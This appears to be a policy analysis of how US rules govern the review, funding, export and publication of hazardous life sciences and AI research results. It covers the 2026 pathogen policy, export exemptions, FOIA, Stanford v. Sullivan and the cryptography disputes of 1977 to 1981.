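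Earlier US rules relied on lists of pathogens, whereas the new definition covers any agent. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some scientists who support tighter regulation feared the vague wording would make the rules harder to apply. In 虎嗅网's report, one long-standing supporter, the Stanford epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, thought the policy could prove too loose or too strict, and Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, said it was meant to have a chilling effect on all infectious disease research.

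### Who reviews a risky project

The lead researcher first judges whether a proposal meets either definition, and must state the answer in writing. If it might, the researcher works with an institutional review entity, a university committee of at least five people with expertise in the life sciences, to weigh the risks and benefits before applying. If an agency then considers funding the project, the researcher and the committee write a fuller assessment and a plan for reducing the risks.

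The agency sends these documents to an independent third-party review board, which serves the whole government and should normally answer within 90 days. The board's members must cover many fields, including microbiology, cybersecurity and law enforcement. Artificial intelligence and computational biology are not among the required fields, though the board can add other relevant ones.

The board only makes a recommendation, and the agency decides. Two bills introduced in Congress in March 2025 would have gone further by having an independent board review and approve funding for high-risk life sciences research, GAO reported.

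This system relies heavily on the first person to look at a project. The board may audit up to a quarter of researchers' safety declarations each year to check that they are not wrongly declaring their work safe. A researcher or university that breaks the rules can lose current grants and become ineligible for federal life sciences money for up to five years. Researchers who overstate a risk face no such penalty, so a cautious university will probably send too many projects to review.

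### What the policy says about publication

The policy gives nobody a general power to block a paper's publication. If a journal tells authors to identify covered research in their cover letters, the authors must describe their precautions, the status of the university's review, and any limits on information that came with their funding. Journals "should consider" setting up review procedures for such papers, and editors "could consider" stricter review than usual.

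The firmer controls come earlier, in the plan for reducing risks. This plan can include alerting journal publishers before submitting a manuscript, restricting transfers of technology, and "other information sharing management". The agency makes following the approved plan a condition of the grant. That condition also helps researchers if NIH later asks why they have not shared their data. NIH accepts government prohibitions and existing agreements as reasons for limiting access, and the condition would probably count as one or the other.

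Universities must also "avoid public release of information compromising national security" or the safety and security of life sciences research. The drafters probably had oversight records in mind, because the sentence ends a paragraph on how universities monitor their research, and nearly the same limits apply to the review board's annual public report. Read on its own, though, the sentence would stop a university from publishing a hazardous result, whatever it had promised in a data plan. The policy does not address how this duty fits with NIH's or the NSF's sharing rules, and elsewhere the U.S. Government stresses the importance of sharing the results of life sciences research.

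### The carve-out for computational research

Unless an entity of concern is involved, the policy does not prohibit purely computational research, even if researchers use models to design "novel forms of biological agents". It applies only when a proposal includes plans to make or modify an agent that resulted from such research and would meet one of the definitions.

The virus team can therefore train its model and rank the mutations most likely to defeat a vaccine. If it then wants to build live viruses with the top ten mutations to see whether they escape the vaccine, it is trying to disrupt the effectiveness of an immunisation, the second outcome on the list. The government would refuse to fund this, or at least send it to the board. The team could probably still test harmless fragments of viral protein, because something must be capable of causing harm to count as a biological agent.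 The ranked list would be useful to an attacker whichever experiment the team carried out.

Computational teams still have some paperwork despite the carve-out. "Life sciences research" includes bioinformatics, and every federally funded institution must check all its life sciences research against the definitions. The virus team would have to sign a statement about its proposal like everyone else. But both definitions require a biological agent, so the team could truthfully state that its work fell outside them, and nobody would have to ask what the model could do.

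The exception for entities of concern depends on who takes part in the research. The virus team could not use federal money for joint work with a partner at a listed foreign institution, even on a harmless model, but it could get funding for a very dangerous model if it had no such partner.

Being left out of the review also puts a cautious team at a disadvantage. A laboratory that goes through the review can receive a federal condition that limits what it shares. The virus team gets no such condition, so it has to persuade NIH on its own that its ranked list is too dangerous for a public repository.

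OSTP will convene an interagency group to monitor developments where biology and AI meet, including in silico research. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) notes that the policy alludes to AI risks but does not call for a ban on using AI in hazardous biology. The group has no stated power to review projects or restrict results. However, OSTP must revisit the policy at least every four years and take new technology into account.

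### Arguments for and against leaving models out

On April 3–4, 2025, a month before the executive order, the National Academies held a workshop, sponsored by the NSF, on how to share computational biology safely. About 250 people from government, universities, companies, charities and publishing took part. The published proceedings record individual views and are not recommendations from the academies.

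Participants raised several points that support the carve-out. In silico work typically poses no risk by itself. Turning a design into a toxin or virus still usually takes specialised knowledge, money and a laboratory. Openness also helps scientists develop defences against natural outbreaks and deliberate attacks, so restrictions could leave people less safe.

Others saw more danger in the models. Some argued that AI tools were making biological design accessible to people without deep expertise, and that in silico models might match or exceed the capabilities that existing oversight was meant to catch. A model's stated purpose may also be a poor guide to its risks. A tool for predicting what proteins do could help someone design a harmful one, much as a 3D printer sold for other purposes can make a gun.

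Many participants also stressed that release is immediate, worldwide and permanent. This seems to me the best argument against waiting until someone plans a laboratory experiment.

The carve-out works well against accidents, because a virus cannot leak from a laboratory that never made it. It does much less against deliberate misuse. The policy takes effect when someone applies for a federal grant to make the agent, which a person who wants to build a weapon from the virus team's list will not do.

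Many at the workshop favoured a tiered system, in which most research would pass quickly and only the riskiest would face closer review and possibly limits on sharing. Several suggested "if-then" commitments, in which researchers agree in advance what they will do if a model reaches a certain capability. The virus team, for example, might promise to restrict access to its predictions if more than a set share of them held up in laboratory tests. With such commitments, nobody has to know at the application stage how dangerous the model will be.

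Participants also said the existing frameworks should be expanded to explicitly cover computational work, and a majority suggested a working group to write a framework for information hazards. The 2026 policy explicitly mentions computational work, but mainly to exclude it.

### Do the board and guidance exist yet?

The agencies had 90 days, until October 18, 2026, to set up the review board. Their guidance for universities was due within 120 days, by November 17. The policy's introduction allows 180 days for agency guidance, until January 16, 2027, but NIH uses the shorter deadline. CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* also expected implementation in mid-November.

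Both of the earlier dates have passed, and there seems to have been no public announcement of either the board or the guidance by early December. An agency could still have issued its own guidance with little publicity. The lack of an announcement is a little surprising because ASPR, the federal health preparedness agency, had promised a "public-facing" board in its summary of the policy.

The delay matters most to projects that are already on hold. NIH's July 28 notice, *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), says that research the agency had flagged as potentially dangerous will stay paused until NIH's own requirements are in place. The general suspension ends only once agencies have issued guidance and the review system is working. Universities must also set up their review entities and name an official contact by mid-January, according to *Washington Update*,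 a bulletin from FASEB, a federation of biology societies.

### AI findings outside biology

An NSF-funded computer science team might train an AI agent to find flaws in software and write the code to exploit them. The agent could help companies protect their systems or help criminals break into them. The 2026 policy covers only life sciences research, so neither the institutional review entity nor the federal board would have any role.

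The data-sharing rules of the NSF, NIH and DOE have no comparable category for cyberattack capability, and no specialist board to assess it. An individual grant programme may set its own conditions. Otherwise the team can tick "Dual Use Concerns" on the NSF form, which applies to every field, and NSF reviewers will judge whether the explanation is reasonable. Those reviewers may be machine learning experts who have never estimated how much a tool would help a criminal. Horizon Europe comes closer to a general system, since its security scrutiny covers misuse in any field and involves national security experts. However, that scrutiny happens before the research begins.

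Private disclosure, the custom in computer security, works for each flaw the agent finds. But patching those flaws doesn't make the agent itself safe to release, because it may find flaws in thousands of other programs. The team still has to decide whether to release the weights, and the custom doesn't designate anyone for it to consult.

### Universities and research institutes

An institution can set up its own procedure for deciding what to share. *Living Framework and Guidelines for Information Disclosure in Biosecurity* (Atanda, Nicotra and colleagues, 2025) describes one developed at RAND, a US policy research organisation, for its own work on biological threats, and offers it as a model for other institutions. The procedure covers hazardous information, including from AI in biology, so it could apply to teams that don't handle pathogens.

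Researchers submit a short form with their proposal. The form usually takes under 30 minutes to fill in. If they see no information hazard and their managers agree, they have little more to do. A longer form is due within eight weeks of the start of the project, and no later than its midpoint. The team repeats both forms at the end of the project, before publication. This timing would suit the virus team, which learns that its predictions are dangerous only after the work is under way.

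In the longer form, researchers score the likelihood of misuse from 1 to 5, and they and their managers assess how bad the consequences would be and how well others could prevent, detect or trace misuse. The averaged scores place the project in a five-by-five grid, which leads to one of four outcomes:

- At low risk, the team goes ahead without restrictions.
- At intermediate risk, it publishes its results but leaves out the hazardous parts, such as the method or a sensitive dataset.
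- At high risk, it does the research but shares the results only with selected people who need them.
- At critical risk, it does not do the research.

A project with a likelihood score of 3 and a consequence score of 2, for example, would be at intermediate risk.

Atanda and colleagues warn against relying on the grid alone, especially for unlikely but catastrophic events. The lowest likelihood score might cover both a 0.01% and a 1% chance. If the harm would be the same, the expected harm is 100 times greater in the second case, yet both projects get the same score. For such events, they recommend calculating the expected harm more directly and using careful judgement. This matters for dangerous biological models, where the most serious outcomes are often the least likely.

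The organisation's leaders make the final decision. They can convene a review entity of internal and outside experts, but it only advises them. Leaders know the project well and can act quickly, but they also have an interest in publishing impressive work and avoiding embarrassment. The framework's developers accept that self-regulation can fall short. They tested their questions in a tabletop exercise and in dry runs on RAND projects. These tests are evidence that researchers can complete the forms, but not that the forms improve decisions.

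A RAND-style decision also does not bind a funder. If the virus team's university concluded that only vaccine makers should see the ranked list, the team would still need to state that limit in its NIH data plan and give an acceptable reason. The completed forms might help, because they would show that people other than the authors had considered the danger.

Institutions have had little outside help with such questions. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity, a federal panel of experts, was originally supposed to advise on difficult dual-use experiments. Snyder and others, cited by Atanda and colleagues, report that officials have rarely consulted the board and that it has given no such advice since the 2012 controversy over bird flu papers.

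### Preprint servers

If an institution has no procedure, or its procedure misses a hazard, screeners at a preprint server may be the first outsiders to see the paper. NIH's proposed preprint rule would make this more common. *The Biosecurity Blind Spot* (Sharma, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports that bioRxiv, the best-known server for biology, screens submissions but puts speed ahead of the in-depth risk assessment typical of journals. It also reports that bioRxiv's dual-use policy had not changed meaningfully since the rise of generative AI.

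They tried to measure how much potentially sensitive material already appears there. They collected the titles and abstracts of 52,713 preprints from 2024 and 2025. A keyword search for dangerous pathogens, toxins, laboratory methods and policy terms narrowed these to 2,361, or 4.5%. They then had GPT-4.1, an OpenAI language model, score the 1,000 most recent from 0 to 5 on each of 17 criteria. Nine criteria came from the 2024 policy's dual-use category, three came from its pandemic category, and five were the researchers' own measures of technical detail. The model scored each paper three times, with the criteria in a different order each time, and the researchers flagged a paper if its average on any criterion reached 3.

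The pipeline flagged 232 of the 1,000 papers. The keyword search had already removed more than 95% of bioRxiv papers, so the 23% rate does not apply to bioRxiv as a whole. If the 1,000 were typical of the 2,361, the pipeline would flag about 550 papers in all, or roughly 1% of the original collection.

Sharma and colleagues tested the model on two comparison groups of 500 papers each. Random papers from arXiv, a server mainly for physics, mathematics and computer science, averaged 0.001 out of 5 across all the criteria, and bioRxiv papers that the keyword search had excluded averaged 0.02. The keyword-selected papers averaged 1.16. This shows that the model can separate papers about dangerous pathogens from papers about other subjects, which is fairly easy. The comparison groups do not test whether the model can separate a risky virology paper from a safe one, which is harder. The study also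 has no error rates, because no experts judged a large sample of the papers to show how often the model was right.

The scores also depended heavily on the model. A second model, gpt-oss-120b, gave the keyword-selected papers an average score of 0.19, about a sixth of GPT-4.1's. A server that used gpt-oss-120b with the same threshold would probably flag far fewer papers.

The researchers measured whether each model agreed with itself across the three runs, using a statistic called Krippendorff's alpha. It equals 1 minus the observed disagreement divided by the disagreement expected by chance, so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. By convention, an alpha of 0.80 is reliable and 0.67 is the minimum for tentative conclusions. GPT-4.1 reached 0.67 on eight of the 17 criteria and 0.80 on none. Its lowest alpha was 0.33, for whether a paper described ways to make or obtain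 a dangerous agent, which means the runs disagreed about two-thirds as much as random scoring would. A server would particularly need a reliable answer to that question. Even perfect agreement would not prove that the scores were correct, since a model can make the same mistake three times.

One of the sample answers given to the model suggests that the model may flag too much. The answer gives 3 out of 5 for "enhancement", enough for a flag, to a study comparing how different strains of H5N1 bird flu spread among hamsters. The stated reason is that differences in transmission imply "adaptation potential", but nothing in the study's title suggests that anyone enhanced a virus.

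A flag therefore means that a model found signs of a sensitive topic in a title or abstract. The researchers stress that it is not evidence that the paper would help an attacker or that its authors did anything wrong. The absence of a flag is also weak evidence that a paper is safe, because the researchers did not examine methods sections, supplements or code, where the details useful to an attacker usually are. The keyword search also depends heavily on the names of known pathogens and toxins, so it could miss a paper on a general protein-design model that mentions none of them.

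One of their suggestions is a checkbox for authors to declare dual-use content when they post a preprint. This would be easy to add and would give servers a reason to look more closely at some papers. But it depends on authors recognising the danger, and careless authors are the most likely to leave the box empty.

### Journal editors

Journals have more time to examine a paper and can send it to experts. On September 30, 2025, the World Health Organization brought together publishers, editors and a preprint publisher to compare how they handle dual-use research. WHO's *Governance of dual-use research* describes three existing practices: authors declare possible concerns, experts review the paper, and editors escalate difficult cases.

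The participants pointed out that definitions of dual-use research differ, that many researchers know little about the subject, and that AI makes risks harder to assess. They called for more consistent assessments, more expertise in new fields and better handling of sensitive data and code. They also discussed the danger that authors will publish elsewhere, because an editor who rejects a paper cannot stop them from sending it to a less careful journal or posting it online.

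Editors still have some influence, because most authors want their papers accepted. They have the most influence when the dangerous part is in the manuscript, as with the virus team's ranked mutations. If the protein-design lab has already uploaded its weights to a public website, deleting the link from the paper would achieve little.

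## What does withholding cost a researcher, and can a government order it?

A researcher who quietly keeps data back will probably get away with it, because funders seldom check. Withholding can create a less obvious legal problem, because US export law exempts results that a lab means to publish but not always those it decides to restrict. A government has less power to make a lab withhold unclassified work than its control of funding suggests.

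### How often researchers share

The largest study of sharing in medicine, *Prevalence and predictors of data and code sharing* (Hamilton, Hong and colleagues, 2023), pooled 105 earlier studies that had checked more than 2.1 million papers in total. It distinguished what authors declared public from what someone could actually obtain. For 2016 to 2021, it estimated that 8% of papers declared public data (95% confidence interval 5% to 11%) and 2% actually shared data publicly (1% to 3%). For code, both figures were below 0.5%. Declarations of public data became more common over time, but actual sharing showed no clear rise.

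The two data figures come partly from different studies, so they don't show that three in four declarations were false. Hamilton and colleagues also judged only eight of the 105 studies to be at low risk of bias. Private requests did somewhat better than public archives, but not reliably. Their success rates ranged from 0% to 37% for data and from 0% to 23% for code. The reviewers had similar trouble when they sought the underlying data from 110 studies of sharing. They found 70 sets already public and obtained 20 of the other 40 by asking.

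None of this measures how often researchers break a funder's rules, because many of the authors had no duty to share and all the papers came out before NIH's 2023 policy. Where journals required sharing, compliance ranged from 0% to 100%. The reviewers also counted data as public only if anyone could get them immediately, so a hazardous dataset available through a well-run access committee would have counted as unshared. A funder that audited its grants this way would penalise researchers who use controlled access.

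Machine-learning researchers share code far more often than medical researchers do. When the NeurIPS conference began asking for code in 2019, about three-quarters of accepted papers included it, by the organisers' count. A missing repository therefore stands out more in AI than in medicine, whatever the funder requires.

Funders have penalized researchers for not making their papers open. *Nature* reported in 2014 that the Wellcome Trust, a British medical charity, had withheld grant payments 63 times in a year for this reason, and that NIH had delayed some continuing grants for it too. There seems to be no publicly known case of a funder ending a grant because a team did not share its data. The difference makes sense because an official can look up a paper in an archive but may not know which datasets a project produced.

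The sanctions in NIH's policy therefore give the virus team little reason to deposit a dangerous dataset. The team could leave the data on a laboratory server and probably hear nothing more. But quiet withholding is a poor safety measure, because nobody outside the team assesses the danger, vaccine makers don't learn that the data exist, and a departing student may take a copy. The team also has to answer direct questions about sharing in its progress reports, and a false answer would be much more serious than a late deposit.

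### How a lab can lose its export exemption

The Export Administration Regulations, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security enforces, require licences to send certain goods, software and technology abroad. "Technology" includes information. Showing controlled technology to a foreign student in an American laboratory also counts as an export to the student's country, which lawyers call a deemed export. (Permanent residents of the United States are exempt.)

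Universities can mostly ignore these rules because of two exemptions. Section 734.7 exempts published information, meaning information available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. Section 734.8, *"Technology" or "software" that arises during, or results from, fundamental research* (2023), exempts research results before publication, provided that the result "is intended to be published". Under the bureau's *Deemed Exports FAQs*, work does not count as fundamental research if the researchers have accepted restrictions on it for proprietary or national security reasons.

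A team can lose the second exemption by accepting someone else's restrictions on publishing its results. Under a Bureau of Industry and Security note to the section, those results do not count as intended for publication until the restrictions end. Some reviews before publication do not forfeit the exemption: a short check for patentable inventions, a sponsor's check for its own confidential information, and, in the Code of Federal Regulations (2024), a federal agency's review of work by its own scientists. The list does not include a safety review of a university's results.

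Under guidance from the University of California Office of the President, research loses its exemption if a sponsor will use its review to consider whether to withhold the results, because the main criterion is "actual and intended openness". An employer's restrictions may have the same effect. According to official questions and answers in the Code of Federal Regulations (2011), which later editions may have replaced, the answer would change if "your employer or another sponsor" restricted publication. A university committee like the one at RAND could therefore end a team's exemption by ordering it to keep a result private.

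A team can also lose the exemption without any outside pressure. A second note to section 734.8 covers researchers and institutions that decide for themselves to restrict a result. Once they do, the result becomes subject to the regulations. For the protein-design lab, which wants to publish its paper but share its weights only with researchers it has vetted, the steps would be as follows:

1. As long as the lab means to publish everything, students of any nationality can work on the model.
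2. The lab decides to restrict the weights. They become subject to the export regulations, while the paper, and anything else the lab still means to publish, stays exempt.
3. The university checks whether the weights match an entry on the Commerce Control List. Most academic work matches nothing specific, and then the lab needs a licence only for a few destinations, barred recipients and weapons-related uses. But the list does include technology for developing or producing certain pathogens and toxins.
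4. If the weights match such an entry, giving a copy to a Chinese student in the lab would probably require a licence. Giving one to a German student probably would not, because the requirement depends on the country. The same test applies to each approved user abroad.

The second step is fairly certain, but most labs would fall outside the regulations at the third. The regulations control information that is specifically responsible for making a listed item work, and a general protein-design model has many other uses. The virus team is more likely to be covered because, if its virus is on the list, a ranking of the mutations that defeat a vaccine looks much more like technology for developing a listed pathogen.

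The licence requirement would apply mainly to the most hazardous results, which also most need careful sharing. As under EU export law, posting a file for everyone can take less paperwork than sending it to one trusted laboratory abroad. Requiring a licence is defensible as export policy, since the government has reason to care who receives a pathogen design, but it gives researchers an incentive to post publicly, which is riskier. Violating the requirement can bring heavy fines and, if deliberate, prison.

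Under these rules, delaying publication puts the exemption at less risk than controlling access does. A team that waits six months while vaccine makers act, and really intends to publish afterwards, can still argue that its results are intended for publication. It should write that intention down, since an open-ended delay would be hard to distinguish from a decision to restrict. According to the bureau's FAQs, the exemption applies to research intended for publication even if no journal ever accepts it.

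### Present controls on model weights

The United States first placed export controls on model weights in January 2025. The rule covered closed models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations and exempted models whose weights were already public. Almost no university model comes near that threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token (a small unit of training data), so a model with a billion parameters trained on a trillion tokens needs about 6 × 10<sup>21</sup> operations, or about 1/17,000 of the threshold.

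In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule containing this control and told its staff not to enforce it. No replacement specifically for weights seems to be in force. The White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026), published in August, promises to keep export controls up to date with new technologies, but its passage on those controls discusses drones, missile technology and Americans' personal data. The strategy also revises the government's list of critical technologies, which includes AI. AIP's *The Week of Aug 24, 2026* (2026) notes that officials use the list in export controls, but being listed does not by itself create a licence requirement.

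A university lab has to ask what its model weights can do, because their size will almost never matter. The question also makes sense for safety, but an export office may have no one who can answer it.

### Freedom-of-information requests

Researchers can also lose control of data through the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request records from a federal agency. The Supreme Court ruled in 1980 that data held by a private grant recipient are not agency records, so requesters could not obtain them under the Act. Congress partly reversed this in 1998, and the resulting rule is in section 200.315 of the federal grant regulations.

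The rule covers only data related to published findings from a federal grant, and only if an agency used those findings in developing an action with the force of law, such as a regulation. If someone requests such data, the agency must obtain them from the grant recipient, who must hand them over within a reasonable time. The rule excludes preliminary analyses, drafts, trade secrets and private medical information, but it has no separate exception for data that could help someone do harm.

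This route is narrow. If CDC used the virus team's predictions to recommend vaccine strains, the rule would probably not apply, because recommendations aren't binding. If another agency based a regulation on the published finding, a requester could seek the ranked list behind it, even though the team had left it out of the paper. The team could argue that another law protected the list, but its own judgement that the list was dangerous would not be enough.

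Anything the team has already sent to its funder is easier to obtain, because the agency then holds its own record. The act protects classified information, trade secrets and material that another statute keeps confidential, among other things, but it has no general exemption for dangerous knowledge. A cautious team should therefore describe a hazard to its programme officer without attaching the mutations. Officials cannot safely keep the discussion off the record. AIP reported that David Morens, a former official at NIH's infectious disease institute, pleaded guilty to conspiracy charges over efforts to hide messages about coronavirus grants from requests under the act.

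### Classification and the 1985 directive

The government's standard way to keep research secret is to classify it. President Reagan made this the rule for universities in National Security Decision Directive 189 (NSDD-189), issued on September 21, 1985, amid worry that the Soviet Union was exploiting American science. Under the directive, the products of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security requires control, the agency should classify the work, preferably deciding to do so before it awards the grant. Agencies may not restrict unclassified, federally funded fundamental research unless a statute allows it.

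This leaves agencies with few options between full openness and secrecy. Classification suits a weapons laboratory with guards and cleared staff, but it would shut most university teams out of their own projects. President Obama's 2009 order on classification also bars officials from classifying basic research that is not clearly related to national security. The virus team's ranking might qualify, but a model that writes scam messages almost certainly would not.

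NSDD-189 was still in use in 2026. The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, relies on the directive's definition of fundamental research in its guidance for judging the security risks of proposals. Michigan State University's *Department of Defense (Department of War) Updated Risk Matrix for Fundamental Research* dates that guidance to March 9. The guidance lists four risk factors: foreign recruitment programmes, foreign funding, patents and links to prohibited organisations (Department of War, 2026). All four concern whom researchers work with rather than how dangerous their results might be.

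The White House's support is less explicit. In its August strategy, the White House says that American research "remains open", but the passage on research security builds on a memorandum from President Trump's first term and does not cite the 1985 directive, NSDD-189. The July 2026 policy on dangerous biology is hard to reconcile with NSDD-189, because an agency can require a plan for managing sensitive information as a condition of an unclassified grant. Researchers probably could not use the directive to challenge such a requirement, because the directive is a president's instruction to the agencies and a later president can depart from it.

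### Publication review in defence research

Defence funders have the most experience reviewing papers before publication. A standard clause has long forbidden defence contractors to release unclassified information about their work without approval, unless the contracting officer has designated the work in writing as fundamental research. A university's freedom to publish therefore depends largely on getting that designation before it signs the contract.

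In September 2025, COGR, an association of research universities, reported that the department had told its staff to avoid publication reviews and export restrictions on fundamental research unless a statute or regulation explicitly required them. Under this guidance, staff should presume that basic research is fundamental, and that applied research is too when it takes place on a campus. If one contract covers several organisations, staff should avoid restricting the parts that are fundamental research.

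Practice has not always matched policy. In *Publication Restrictions in Federal Research Contracts*, Dreier (2003) described reports from university administrators that more federal agreements were restricting unclassified but "sensitive" results. *Government-sponsored research covered by contract controls* (2010), an older version of the export rules in the Code of Federal Regulations, gave government review with a right to refuse publication as an example of a national security control. A university that accepts such a clause to keep a hazardous result private may therefore also need an export review.

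### Stanford v. Sullivan

The Constitution limits what a funder can put in such a clause. The closest ruling, *Board of Tr. of Leland Stanford Un. v. Sullivan* (1991), came from the US District Court for the District of Columbia and concerned an artificial heart.

In 1989, an NIH institute offered two universities about $1.5 million each for a five-year project on the device. The contract required researchers to give 45 days' notice before publishing preliminary findings. A government contracting officer could object, and then had another 60 days to decide any claim the researchers filed in response. The clause applied to unvalidated findings that could lead to "erroneous conclusions which might threaten public health or safety". Stanford rejected the clause, so NIH gave the contract to St. Louis University.

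Judge Harold Greene ruled for Stanford. A rule that lets officials stop speech in advance, even temporarily, is a prior restraint, which American courts allow only in exceptional cases. Greene held that the First Amendment protects scientific speech as it does political speech. The government conceded that it could not impose this clause on scientists it did not fund, so the remaining question was whether funding the research allowed it to do so.

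A few months earlier, in Rust v. Sullivan, the Supreme Court had let the government bar staff in a federally funded family-planning programme from discussing abortion with patients. Greene gave two reasons why the Stanford case was different. First, clinic staff could still speak freely outside the programme, whereas Stanford's researchers could not discuss their preliminary findings anywhere, even on their own time. Second, the Supreme Court had written that vague or overbroad grant conditions could not control speech at universities. Greene found this clause plainly vague because it did not specify how likely or serious a threat had to be, and the officer who decided did not have to be a scientist. The court ordered the government to award Stanford the contract without the clause.

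A grant condition forbidding AI researchers to publish "anything that might endanger the public" would have the same faults. A narrower condition might survive if it covered only the weights of a model trained under the grant, set a measurable threshold for danger, and gave the decision to qualified reviewers with a deadline. Greene doubted that anyone could separate what Stanford's lead surgeon had learned on the project from what he knew after almost 20 years of work on artificial hearts. Weights are easier to separate because they are a file, and it is clear whether the project produced it. A condition limited to weights would also leave the team free to discuss everything else.

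The government would also have a stronger argument about danger. Greene saw no real public health hazard in early reports on a device that only 20 patients could receive. Instructions for making a weapon could be a real hazard, and in 1979 a federal judge temporarily blocked a magazine article on the design of the hydrogen bomb, before the government dropped the case. Courts have not settled how far, if at all, model weights count as speech, although the dispute over exporting encryption software raised a similar question about code.

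Stanford v. Sullivan is a trial court's decision, so it does not bind other courts. The Supreme Court later strengthened one of its reasons in 2013, when it struck down a grant condition that controlled what recipients said outside the funded programme. It had weakened the other in a 1998 case about arts grants, where it was more tolerant of vague standards when the government acts as a patron. Lower courts have continued to apply the First Amendment to research funding. COGR described a 2025 ruling that cancelled the government's freeze and termination of Harvard's grants, partly on free speech grounds, and expected an appeal.

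None of this stops researchers from choosing to withhold a result, since the First Amendment restrains only the government. Stanford also did not challenge the parts of the clause that protected patients' personal details and companies' confidential information. Funders can also refuse to pay for a line of research, as they do under the 2026 biology policy, which avoids most of the problem of prior restraint.

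### The 2026 grant proposal

The government may soon gain more indirect influence over what researchers publish. On May 29, 2026, the White House's Office of Management and Budget proposed rewriting the general rules for federal grants (*Regulation for Federal Financial Assistance*, 2026). Forty-one other agencies and departments joined the proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *May 2026 Proposed Rule on Uniform Guidance for Federal Grants* (2026). The law firm Akin Gump explains in *Proposed 2 CFR Part 200 Changes* that the existing rules are framed as guidance to agencies. The proposal would turn them into regulation.

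The clearest change for publication concerns money. The open-access publisher PLOS (2026) objected that researchers could generally no longer charge publication costs to a grant, with exceptions such as costs required by statute. This would not let an agency forbid a paper, since a team could still submit to a journal that charges authors nothing or post a preprint for free. But where an exception required an official's approval, that official would have some say over where a paper appeared.

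Changes to who receives grants, and who keeps them, could matter more. AIP's *The Week of July 13, 2026* (2026) reports that Susan Collins, the Republican who chairs the Senate Appropriations Committee, criticised the proposal's provisions for terminating grants and for having political appointees review awards before agencies issue them. An agency that can easily end a grant doesn't need a publication clause to make researchers careful. That could push them either to publish hazardous results or to withhold them. The Office of Management and Budget's examples of wasteful spending include both laboratories doing gain-of-function research and studies that nobody can replicate. The virus team might therefore upset officials by publishing its ranking, or by withholding the data that others need to check it.

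The rule has not taken effect on schedule. AIP reported in August that the White House had received about 165,000 comments and planned for the rule to start on October 1. In November, the NSF dropped a plan to align its own grantmaking with the proposal, at least for now (van Deelen, 2026, *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now*). The rule was still a proposal on December 7, when *Proposed OMB rule would upend scientific research, experts say* (McLean, 2026) reported warnings from scientific and higher education experts that it would undercut peer review.

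## What happened when publicly funded results were held back?

Governments have seldom asked the researchers they fund to hold back unclassified results, so the evidence comes from a few cases. In disputes over cryptography and bird flu, officials tried to restrain scientists who wanted to publish, and nearly all the results became public. In two later AI cases, the people who produced the results chose to keep part of them private and have largely succeeded.

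### Cryptography, 1977 to 1981

Until the 1970s, the most advanced American work on codes took place in secret at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects the government's own. In 1976, Martin Hellman and Whitfield Diffie of Stanford University published the principles behind modern encryption. According to Stanford Magazine's *Keeping Secrets* (2014), which draws on a declassified NSA history, the agency accepted that the two researchers had used no classified material but still regarded their technique as classified.

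The NSF funded some of the academic research on cryptography. It had no openness mandate like today's, but it encouraged grant holders to publish and sometimes required them to. In the spring of 1977, two NSA officials visited the NSF and suggested that a presidential directive gave their agency control of the field. The NSF had already looked for such a directive and found none. Wallerstein (1982), in *Voluntary Restraints on Research with National Security Implications*, recounts that the NSF agreed to send cryptography proposals to the NSA for review, but would not accept advice against funding a proposal unless the NSA gave reasons.

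Pierce (1984), in *Public Cryptography, Arms Export Controls, and the First Amendment*, argued that the NSA had acquired control of the NSF's funding for cryptography research. The NSF later funded two proposals over the NSA's objections, which suggests otherwise. The NSA also reviewed and approved the application that mattered most, from Ron Rivest of MIT, who used the money to help develop RSA, an encryption system that became a foundation of internet security. In its own history, the agency complains that Rivest's proposal "was so general that the Agency did not spot the threat". Reviewers of today's data plans also have trouble spotting threats in general descriptions.

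In July 1977, Joseph Meyer, an NSA employee, wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, giving only his home address. He warned that researchers might be prosecuted under arms export law for presenting papers on cryptography. The NSA's director, Bobby Ray Inman, denied that the agency had tried to suppress the work, and a Senate committee found that Meyer had acted alone. Martin Hellman, a cryptographer at Stanford, consulted the university's lawyer, who thought publication was legal but could not rule out a prosecution. Hellman presented the papers that October in place of two graduate students, whom the university would have found harder to defend, and the government took no action.

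The government silenced one NSF-supported researcher for about two months in 1978. George Davida, at the University of Wisconsin–Milwaukee, had applied for a patent on an encryption device in October 1977. About six months later, the patent office ordered him to tell nobody except federal agents how it worked, under threat of a $10,000 fine and two years in prison. Wallerstein notes that the order gave no justification, end date or route of appeal. The government lifted it in June 1978 after public protests. The NSA then required a board of senior staff to agree before it requested another such order.

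The government's legal position was weak as well. In May 1978, the Justice Department advised the president's science adviser that using arms export rules to stop private scientists from publishing cryptographic ideas was unconstitutional. It thought that a review before publication might be lawful with precise guidelines and proper safeguards. Inman disagreed with the opinion, which did not bind the NSA. According to Stanford Magazine, he also tried unsuccessfully to get a law on cryptographic research passed.

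The dispute then moved to the terms of grants. In the summer of 1980, the NSA told the NSF that publishing the probable results of two proposals, by Rivest and Leonard Adleman, would seriously damage national security. It suggested that both researchers apply to the NSA for money instead. Adleman refused, fearing that the work would be classified. The NSF funded him that December on the new condition that he notify it of any result that might need classification, let it review the material, and wait up to 60 days for a decision before publishing.

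MIT objected to this wording when the NSF offered it to Rivest. MIT considered the clause unnecessary because it already sent its cryptography papers to the NSA whenever it sent them to other experts for comment. The two sides negotiated milder terms, and Rivest received the grant in September 1981. Unlike the clause that a court later struck down in the Stanford heart case, the 60-day clause had a specific purpose (to decide whether to classify a result) and a deadline after which the researcher could publish.

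### The voluntary review scheme

At the NSA's request, the American Council on Education set up a nine-member group, with NSF money, to find a compromise. It included mathematicians, computer scientists and the NSA's general counsel. The members, none of whom had sought a security clearance, rejected compulsory review, partly because they felt unable to judge how much secrecy the country needed.

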